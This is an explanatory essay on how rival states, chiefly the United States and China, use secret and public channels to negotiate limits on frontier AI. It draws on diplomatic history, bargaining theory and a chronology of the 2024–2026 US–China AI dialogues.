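# Secret and public channels for negotiating limits on frontier AI between rival states

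## What do secret and public channels mean in AI diplomacy?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them. States that compete to build it, above all the United States and China, may still want to agree on limits. They can negotiate in public, in secret, or openly on some points and secretly on others. The choice affects which compromises domestic politics allow a leader to make and how much each side believes the other.

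The US and Chinese governments already discuss AI. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, found that neither leader seemed interested in the slower pace that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted.

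### What rivals might limit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists dangers that states might want to reduce: AI systems beyond human control, military AI that upsets deterrence, misuse such as an engineered pandemic, and rising unemployment. A state that has fallen behind may also fear its rival's lead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless it can verify an American slowdown. Both sides also have reason to fear limits, which would reduce their economic gains from AI and could give the lead to whichever side cheated.

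An agreement could cover any of the following:

- Training compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training a model. Finke assumes a ceiling on it, which the parties would raise in steps, and that would make it a limit on pace as well. Progress would continue under the ceiling, because better data and better algorithms also improve models.
- Automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats research restrictions as a second pillar beside chip controls. Developers could keep serving their existing models but could not work on more capable ones.
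- Dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two ways to police these once a dangerous model exists: detect forbidden work on the chips, or verify that the chips run only approved models.
- Military use, for example a rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch.
- The release of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model, and no government can call it back.
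- Duties to test models and to notify the other side of results or accidents. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to full restrictions.

Commitments on frontier AI differ a good deal in how much checking they need. A duty to report accidents needs little more than a contact on each side. A compute ceiling needs somebody to monitor the chips, and the parties then have to decide who learns the findings.

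### Four things a government can hide

Anthony Wanis-St. John, writing about Israel and the Palestinians in *Back-Channel Negotiation* (2006), noted that research on secret talks depends on learning their "existence, conduct, and outcome." The fact that talks are taking place, what the negotiators say, and what they agree to are separate secrets. A deal with inspections adds a fourth, the monitoring results.

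An invented case shows how secret and public channels differ. Two rival states, Arden and Brell, negotiate a ceiling on training runs, and inspectors from each then visit the other's data centres.

The governments could hide only the existence of the talks. Delegates would meet unannounced for six months, and the governments would publish the minutes and the treaty on the day of signing, and every inspection report later. Citizens would learn everything, but too late to influence the bargaining. The governments could instead announce each round and publish the treaty and the inspection reports but seal the minutes, so that nobody outside learns that Brell first demanded a ceiling half as high. A third option is to televise the debates, in which both sides argue over several possible ceilings, but put the chosen figure in an unpublished annex. Outsiders could then read the inspectors' measurements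 without knowing whether they show a breach. Finally, the governments could publish everything except the inspection reports, which they would send only to each other. If Arden then ran an oversized training job, Brell's government would know about it without Arden's parliament finding out.

The unpublished annex is a secret agreement, a deal whose existence or terms the parties hide. A public deal reached through secret talks is not a secret agreement. *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) recounts how negotiators for Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) travelled to Norway by roundabout routes in 1993 and met in obscure places to avoid detection. The two sides then announced the result on the White House lawn.

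### Channels and tracks

Front channels are official talks that states acknowledge, while back channels are authorised talks that they hide from the public and often from parts of their own governments. Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, hid his dealings with China and Russia from the US secretary of state. When a South African minister began meeting the imprisoned Nelson Mandela in the 1980s, President P. W. Botha approved the contact but insisted that other cabinet members not be told for the time being. Wanis-St. John, who gives both examples, compares back channels to black markets because they run beside the official negotiation or replace it.

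Front-channel talks can be held behind closed doors. As Pruitt points out, the public does not usually witness them but knows that they are happening. If two governments announce that their officials will discuss AI in Vienna on Tuesday and then admit no reporters, the session is confidential but still a front channel. Legislators can demand a briefing about it, which they cannot do about a meeting they have never heard of. Some writers define back channels more loosely. *Back Channel Negotiations*, for instance, counts any nonpublic effort by two or more parties to tackle an issue, which might include an announced but closed session. The stricter definition seems more useful for AI talks because it separates closed talks that outsiders know about from secret ones, which they have much less chance to object to.

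Some channels fall between secret and public. In the years before the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, messages between the British government and Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, passed through the moderate politician John Hume and through Irish officials. People knew that some of these men were talking to each other, but not that their conversations formed a chain linking London to Adams. Pruitt counts the chain as a back channel for that reason. A well-advertised AI conference could also serve as a back channel.

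Diplomats also sort talks by who attends. Track 1 brings together officials, Track 2 only private experts, and Track 1.5 a mixture of the two. These labels do not show whether talks are secret. For example, Pruitt uses the term "track one-and-one-half" for a 1985 meeting between white South African businessmen and exiled leaders of the African National Congress, and newspapers covered it heavily.

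Private experts lack the power to commit a government, but they can acquire it. Wanis-St. John holds that secret Track 2 talks become a back channel once the participants receive an official mandate. The Norwegian talks moved in that direction. Two professors in close touch with the Israeli government represented its side in the first five of twelve rounds, and officials led the delegation in the last seven. AI scientists who meet foreign colleagues to compare safety research are taking part in Track 2 talks, but their role becomes closer to that of envoys if their governments give them an offer to carry.

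### Wilson's open covenants

The best-known demand for public diplomacy comes from Woodrow Wilson. The Office of the Historian's *Fourteen Points* describes how he presented Congress with fourteen points for ending the First World War on 8 January 1918. The first point called for treaties to be "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", and for diplomacy to proceed "always frankly and in the public view". Taken literally, this rules out private negotiations as well as secret treaties.

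Wilson meant less than this. In a letter to the senators in June 1918, after the Senate had rejected a proposal to discuss treaties in public, he explained that negotiators should work without undue publicity and that governments should publish the completed treaties, according to the Dominion's *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), a short cable in a New Zealand newspaper. In October, Wilson's envoy Edward House asked Frank Cobb, a newspaper editor, and Walter Lippmann, the secretary of the expert committee, to explain each point more fully, and cabled the result to the president for approval. In that memorandum, which survives as House (1918), *Interpretation of the 14 Points Plan*, Cobb and Lippmann allowed confidential negotiation on delicate matters but ruled out secret treaties, secret sections of treaties and secret understandings. Nothing that happened in the private talks would bind anybody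 unless it appeared in the published text, because nations "cannot assume obligations in matters of which they are ignorant".

Of the four secrets, Wilson's rule forbade only the hidden outcome. It did not provide for monitoring. His fourth point asked for "adequate guarantees" that states would reduce their arms, but Cobb and Lippmann conceded that nobody had yet determined what the guarantees should be.

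At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Wilson made full use of the latitude he had kept to negotiate in private. Robert Lansing, his secretary of state and a member of the American delegation, writes with some bitterness in *The Peace Negotiations* (1921) that the open sessions were formalities arranged in advance. By his account, the real bargains came from private meetings and, from late March, from a Council of Four made up of Wilson and the prime ministers of Britain, France and Italy. Delegates from smaller countries did not learn the terms, and the American commissioners other than House had to get news of their own president's negotiations from foreigners.

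Lansing had argued against this method at the time and lost, so his account is a critic's. The Council was a front channel that met in private. Its existence was public, and the press nicknamed its members "The Olympians". Wilson's private interviews with foreign leaders, which he seldom reported even to his colleagues, came closer to a back channel. He arguably kept his word by the standard of the October memorandum, since the finished treaty did become public. But the delegates and the public had taken "openly arrived at" literally, and by Lansing's account many of them stopped believing that Wilson was sincere. A government that promises "transparent" AI talks risks the same loss of trust unless it specifies which of the four things it will disclose.

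### The second table

Wilson also lost the treaty at home, where the Senate refused its consent. The political scientist Robert Putnam built a general model of this kind of difficulty in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), where he argued that international negotiation is a two-level game. At Level I, a leader bargains with the foreign government. At Level II, the leader needs approval at home, where people can accept or reject the result but cannot amend it without reopening the talks abroad.

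Putnam calls this second step ratification. The term covers both a formal vote, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate, and the consent of a ministry, an industry or an army without which the deal would fail in practice. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. The model therefore also applies to one-party states. China's leaders would presumably need the cooperation of their military and their AI companies to carry out a limit on AI.

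A country's "win-set" is the set of all Level I agreements that would win the necessary support at home. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. For example, Arden and Brell might negotiate a ceiling on training runs, on a scale from 0 (a near-total halt) to 100 (no effective limit). Arden is ahead in AI, and its domestic side would accept any ceiling of 30 or more. Brell's domestic side would accept any ceiling up to 60. Any ceiling from 30 to 60 could then pass in both countries. If Arden's parliament raises the majority it requires, so that nothing under 50 can pass, the range shrinks to 50–60 and Arden gets better terms. If it demands unanimity and the minimum rises to 70, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one.

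A negotiator with a small win-set has little room at home, so he can credibly refuse to give more, but he may also fail to deliver what he has promised. Putnam calls this failure involuntary defection and notes that the other side often cannot tell it from deliberate cheating. Win-sets also shrink when people expect little harm from having no agreement, because they will reject more of the agreements on offer. A legislature that doubts the dangers of AI therefore leaves its negotiators less room than one that fears them. Finke similarly assumes that states with a stronger belief in large-scale AI risk would worry less about their sovereignty.

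Publicity matters in this model because it changes who takes part at Level II. Putnam argues that when an issue becomes politically charged, it often draws in groups that worry less about the consequences of failure, and the win-set shrinks. This is one reason diplomats value secrecy. Another is what later writers call audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public threat or promise. Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919, when he toured the United States to rally support for the treaty, but he did not win enough to get it ratified.

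Secrecy and publicity both did damage in the quarrel over Fiume, an Adriatic port that Italy claimed at Paris. Lansing blamed secrecy. Some Americans had privately encouraged the Italian delegates to think that Wilson would give way, which led the Italian leaders to start a campaign at home for the port. Wilson publicly refused on 23 April 1919, and Prime Minister Vittorio Orlando left for Rome the next day. The public campaign had left Orlando unable to back down, as Putnam's model predicts. Rallying one's own people proves resolve to the other side, but it can also make it impossible to win support at home for a later compromise.

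Domestic division can also make a deal easier to reach. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus that other governments had been demanding. He acted reluctant to the end, but Putnam found that he privately favoured the policy and could hardly have got it past his opponents at home without the foreign pressure. A leader who wanted stricter AI rules than the domestic industry would accept might likewise welcome a rival's insistence on them. The rival might not realise this, just as most of the American officials at Bonn did not understand what Schmidt was doing.

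## How have the United States and China talked about AI so far?

American and Chinese officials held one formal round of talks on AI in 2024, then let the subject lapse until 2026. They acknowledged these meetings publicly but kept the sessions closed, so all the known official talks have run through a front channel. Private experts from the two countries have been meeting since 2019, sometimes in secret. The public record consists of short official summaries, interviews and participants' recollections, which cover who met and when fairly well but include little about what anyone offered.

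### Experts before officials, 2019–2023

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discussed it publicly on a podcast, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The organisers hope to find areas where the two governments could usefully engage and to build "a body of public knowledge", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

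Another group of experts met in secret. In January 2024 the Financial Times, citing people who had attended, reported that staff of North American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva during 2023. There is no public evidence that anyone at these Track 2 talks had an official mandate, and no published result can be traced to the talks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

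Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on an official AI dialogue when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments presented it as an opening exchange of views, which is also how *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) described it. American officials kept expectations low when they briefed reporters beforehand. In *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024), one of them said that the talks would not aim at any particular deliverable or lead to a joint statement. Each side would explain its domestic rules and what it meant by "risk" and "safety".

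The two governments then published separate readouts, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, such as export controls on chips. The two governments announced no joint project or rules.

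The make-up of the delegations may have contributed to the stall at Geneva. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who specialise in AI safety and critical technologies. China's delegation came under the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and the agencies with technical expertise played a supporting role. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, whereas Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also links the stall to the make-up of the delegations and recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts.

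This explains why the first session had little substance better than it explains why there was no second. The two governments agreed to hold another, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* recorded, but it never took place. After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in an AI safety dialogue, and the bargaining between the two countries moved to chips and computing power. The change of government in Washington therefore seems at least as important as who attended the Geneva session. The delegates there already had privacy, since the session was closed, but neither side had come to strike a bargain.

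Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced afterwards that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the most concrete result of the Biden period, and at least two groups have claimed some credit for it, as described below.

### The restart in 2026

In 2026 the finance ministries took over the subject. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, led quiet preparations before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May.

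China made the first official announcement on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (CGTN, 2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan on television. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to discuss between competitors, and added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups.

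Bessent also ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements and said they could begin within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China did not confirm that schedule and published nothing on the agenda. The talks began after four months. The new date had leaked in July, when Reuters cited several unnamed sources who expected a meeting in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

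Officials kept preparing the talks while their governments criticized each other in public. The Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers, and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook".

The session took place in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for an eighth round of trade consultations. Within a day, the Chinese side disclosed in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the teams had discussed AI. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some newspapers shortened this to "first AI dialogue",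 which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. The governments released no transcript, so it is not known how He Lifeng replied or whether either side asked for anything in return.

MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July that the talks stay a modest exchange of technical practice and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The move to the trade mechanism could make that separation harder to keep, because the same negotiators are also settling tariffs and looser chip controls are among Xi's main requests. On the other hand, a Treasury secretary who meets his counterpart regularly can keep AI on the agenda, which the Geneva delegations did not do.

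### Two texts from one summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xinhua published Beijing's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), about ten hours after the White House account. AI was the seventh of its eight items.

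The table compares the two texts. The American wording comes from *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
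| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no agreement on the term |

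Apart from the name of the technology, the texts are so similar that officials had probably agreed on the wording. The American wording is slightly more flexible about the date, because a meeting in October would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November".

The only real contradiction is over the name. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term that Trump prefers and had just used at the United Nations. When reporters asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China "respects their choice of the term", quoted in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson politely accepted the Americans' use of the term without adopting it or openly denying what the White House had published the night before.

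The disagreement could affect what the two sides think they have promised. Many researchers, and the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence mentioned earlier, use "superintelligence" for a future system that far exceeds human abilities, but the Trump administration applies it to AI in general. If a criminal group used an ordinary model to attack a power grid, that would clearly be an AI incident, but a lawyer could dispute whether it was an "SI incident". Neither government has published a definition of "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

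The Chinese list ends with a separate military promise, which does not mention AI, to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

After the summit, a person involved in China's side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a Chinese commentary account, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss details in November. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), proposes an agenda. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to do so. This agenda goes well beyond either summit text, but it is the account's own and does not show that Chinese negotiators had made these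 demands of the Americans.

### Trump in public, Bessent in New York

But on 22 September, two days after the New York session, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said that this was also China's position, and that the Department of Justice was the American guardrail. Within hours, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

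Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, compared these statements with Bessent's proposal and saw an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. This reading has some merit, since someone who had heard only the president would not have expected his Treasury secretary to offer China a formal channel on AI.

But the gap is weak evidence that secrecy made the offer possible. Bessent made the proposal in a closed meeting, then told the press about it before the summit began. Five days after the New York session, the White House included the agreed channel in a fact sheet. The administration would be unlikely to have publicized the proposal so soon if it had needed to hide it from its supporters.

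Trump's rejection of global rules can be reconciled with Bessent's proposal, because an alert line between two governments doesn't limit what anyone may build. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the same distinction after the summit. He welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the UN Security Council for much more on 23 September: first a few agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Bessent's proposal resembled the last of these but covered only two countries.

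In Putnam's terms, Trump may have been shrinking his own win-set, the range of agreements he could get accepted at home. A president who tells his supporters that no new guardrails are needed will find it politically harder to accept a limit on AI later, but can still agree to a telephone line with little difficulty. On this reading, his public posture limited what the private talks could achieve rather than concealing them. Alternatively, the Treasury and the president's science office may simply disagree, or Trump may not have a settled view, since he spoke in favour of "some guardrails" in May.

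No published document or leak shows that Bessent offered or heard anything in New York that the two sides could not have said in public, so there is no public evidence that secrecy mattered. Such an exchange may still have taken place, since the minutes are closed.

### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, officials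 still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The official Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), written for Xinhua (Yang and Wang, 2026), contains one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The readout also reports that Trump asked for closer cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It uses the American term for Trump's words and the ordinary Chinese term for AI for Xi's, which is consistent with the Foreign Ministry's answer in September.

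On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) adds that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

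The Chinese readout contains no such pledge. It records Xi's call for human control of AI but does not mention the armed forces in that context. The only result it presents as agreed by both sides is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries. Bessent may have been paraphrasing Xi and adding the military application himself. Or the presidents may have made a real commitment that China preferred not to publish, which would make the agreement secret on the Chinese side and public on the American side. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, and a Chinese officer relying only on the readout would not know that the pledge existed.

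There is also no public record that the dialogue round due in November took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("China-US AI dialogue: what should they discuss next?"), an opinion article of 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month. As of 5 December, there was no known news report of the round in English or Chinese, and no known readout from either government. The Shenzhen readout does not mention the round either.

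Officials may have postponed the round. They may instead have treated the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, and Bessent's remark that it would "advance" the dialogue gives this some support. They could also have met secretly, but this seems less likely because both governments published readouts after Geneva, and China disclosed the New York session within a day. A secret meeting would be a real change for a dialogue that both governments have acknowledged.

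Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. In September each leader said he intended to attend the other's summit. The G20 as a whole seems unlikely to agree on rules for AI, because the United States has asked it not to govern the technology.

### What Track 2 participants say they contributed

Unofficial talks continued throughout the two years that officials were silent. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), several American participants described how their meetings were useful.

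The clearest example of the US government using unofficial, or Track 2, meetings much like a back channel concerned military contacts, not AI. China broke off direct talks between the two armed forces after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, said the American side floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about how military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and then took those ideas into the formal negotiation. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the military dialogue.

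Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in Track 2 talks on military AI, went further, saying that the nuclear statement at Lima "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". AI Safety China instead credits the official Geneva session of May 2024. Both could be partly right, if private experts worked out the idea and diplomats carried it to the presidents. But nobody outside the two governments can test whether the statement would have been made without the experts. The principle that a human should decide on a nuclear launch is also simple enough for officials to have thought of it themselves.

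Other participants described more modest benefits. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said that people spoke more candidly because they did not have to reach a public consensus. She heard both sides express a sense of shared vulnerability. Shanahan noticed that the Chinese participants now admitted that China was behind in some areas and still thought the dialogue too important to skip. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank in Washington, said that each side learned the other's red lines through the talks. In his view, the talks can gain time and lay groundwork, but they cannot make up for a lack of leadership and need some support from both governments.

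Beran's account deserves more weight than the others because she received ideas from the unofficial meetings and could see which ones entered the government's own negotiations. Most participants can only report what they said and what happened afterwards. All four witnesses are American, and most have a professional interest in such meetings. Beran is about to become president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which runs several Track 2 dialogues and hosted Bessent's speech in November.

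On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and proposed narrower steps, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. In September the two governments agreed on an incident channel, and in November Bessent spoke of exchanging methods for testing models. Her proposals came before these official steps, and her institute has met with Brookings since 2019, but this does not show that officials got the idea from the experts. Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", and Bessent's staff could have found that precedent without any help from Track 2.

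## Why do leaders bargain more freely in private?

Putnam showed that a leader needs consent at home for any deal. Other scholars have studied how a watching public changes the bargaining itself, mostly in military crises. In their models, a leader who takes a stand in public becomes more believable but finds it harder to back down. The case for private talks rests largely on that difficulty, and it is stronger in theory than in the historical record. A limit on AI also differs in several ways from the threats of war these scholars studied.

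### How a public threat binds a leader

Any government in a dispute can claim that it would rather fight than give in, so its rival has little reason to believe it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, proposed a way for a leader to prove the claim. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition between two leaders, either of whom can attack, give in or raise the stakes at any point. A leader who gives in suffers an audience cost, which grows the longer the public dispute lasts.

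Suppose that Arden threatens Brell over a disputed island. Giving up the island would do Arden's leader 3 points of harm, and a war would do 8. Each week of public threats adds 1 point to the harm from backing down. After five weeks, backing down would do as much harm as war, and from the sixth week the leader would rather fight. Brell's leader can work this out too. A bluffer would probably have backed down in the first week or two, when doing so was less harmful, so a leader who is still escalating in week four is more likely to be serious. Brell can then give way before Arden's leader comes to prefer war.

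The same mechanism can also cause a war. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) criticizes the theory but explains this part of it clearly. A side that visibly locks itself in first wins the dispute, but if both sides lock themselves in before learning which of them cares more, they may fight over something that neither originally thought worth a war.

Fearon expected democracies to gain most from public threats, because their voters can punish a leader more easily. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimated audience costs country by country and found that higher audience costs encourage a state to start disputes, since its opponents are more likely to back down once it can't easily back down itself.

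### Why a private threat can work

The leader who receives a threat also has an audience at home. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a dispute in which both leaders face voters and the one making the threat can do so publicly or privately. A private threat is less believable because the sender can drop it with little penalty. But the other leader can give in to it without being publicly humiliated. Kurizaki showed that these two effects can cancel out, so a private threat with limited credibility can work as well as a fully credible public one.

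In an invented example, Brell's leader loses 10 points if he defies a genuine threat and nothing if he defies a bluff. He loses 4 points if he gives way in private and 7 if he does so in public, where his opponents can call him weak. He should therefore give way to a private threat if he thinks it at least 40% likely to be genuine, but to a public threat only if he thinks it at least 70% likely.

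Kurizaki's historical case is the 1903 Alaska boundary dispute between the United States and Britain, which acted for Canada. The two governments had sent the dispute to a six-member tribunal. Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he would impose the American line by force if the tribunal did not settle the matter. The British member then voted with the three Americans. Because the threat was private, the British government could present the outcome as a legal judgment. Secrecy did less to protect Britain's relations with Canada, as the two Canadian members refused to sign and many Canadians were furious.

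Using survey evidence, Gottfried and Trager (2016) found in *A Preference for War* that bellicose rhetoric from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed from abroad, which gives leaders at home a stronger incentive to fight. They also found that a leader is sometimes most popular after an even split of the disputed good, even when a larger share was possible. If these findings carry over to AI, the same ceiling for both countries might be easier to defend at home than a ceiling that favours one of them, and either would be harder to defend after a public ultimatum.

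### Negotiators who play to the gallery

Governments bargain mostly through delegates, and voters cannot easily tell whether a delegate is serving them well. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, modelled what happens when the public can watch the bargaining. Suppose Brell sends a delegate to negotiate with Arden over a ceiling on training runs. Some of Brell's citizens suspect that she is too close to foreign interests, and they do not know what terms Arden would accept. If she makes a sensible concession in public, they cannot distinguish her from a delegate who has sold them out. She can protect her reputation by demanding more than she expects to get, but if Arden's delegate does the same, the talks may collapse over positions that neither of them believes in.

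When negotiations are private, voters see only the result. Delegates have less reason to posture, but voters also find it harder to catch a disloyal one. Stasavage therefore treats secrecy as a trade-off that depends on how much the public distrusts its representatives. He found support for his hypotheses in eighteenth-century disputes over opening parliaments to the public and in the later dispute over the European Union's Council of Ministers. Neither case involved armed rivals, though the incentive to look tough is probably stronger when the other side is an adversary.

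Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reached a similar result from different assumptions. In their model, the delegates are loyal, but some are better than others at judging what the other side wants. When their employers can watch the whole negotiation, the less skilled delegates bargain more aggressively to look skilled.

Both models compare bargaining that the public watches with bargaining where it sees only the result. They support holding closed sessions, which a front channel can do. The New York session of September 2026 was private in this sense, even though both governments soon disclosed it. Justifying a back channel requires a further reason to hide that the talks are taking place.

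Private bargaining can also harm those who take no part in it. Governments that bring trade disputes to the World Trade Organization must first try to settle them in private consultations. In *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, Kucik and Pelc cite evidence that states settle more readily in private, but they use trade flows to argue that privacy also lets the two parties make deals at other countries' expense. Two AI powers could similarly agree on a limit that suits their own companies and burdens everyone else's.

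### A demand for six points out of ten

*Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) gives one reason to keep the talks themselves secret. It examines why leaders announce demands before negotiations begin. A leader who will be penalized at home for accepting less gains leverage, because the other side knows that concessions have become harder. But if both leaders announce demands and face similar penalties, they both end up worse off.

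Suppose that Arden and Brell have 10 points of benefit to divide, and each gets 2 if the talks fail. One can predict the division with the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side's gain is its payoff minus what it would get without a deal, and the solution is the division with the largest product of the two gains. An even split gives gains of 3 and 3, for a product of 9, while a split of 6 and 4 gives gains of 4 and 2, for a product of 8. So if neither leader has said anything in public, they agree on 5 each.

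Now Arden's leader publicly demands 6, and he loses half a point at home for each point by which the deal falls short. If Arden's share is *x*, and *x* is below 6, the deal is worth *x* − ½(6 − *x*) to him, which simplifies to 1.5*x* − 3. Brell's leader gets 10 − *x*. After subtracting 2 from each, the product to maximise is

(1.5*x* − 5)(8 − *x*).

This is largest when *x* is 17/3, or about 5.67. Arden's leader falls a third of a point short of his demand and loses a sixth of a point for it, which leaves him with 5.5. Brell's leader gets 4.33. The demand helped Arden's leader, even though he did not get all he asked for.

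If Brell's leader also demands 6, the situation is symmetrical again, so they split the 10 points evenly. Each gets one point less than demanded, loses half a point at home as a result, and ends up with 4.5. The table lists Arden's payoff first.

| | Brell makes no demand | Brell demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden makes no demand** | 5, 5 | 4.33, 5.5 |
| **Arden demands 6** | 5.5, 4.33 | 4.5, 4.5 |

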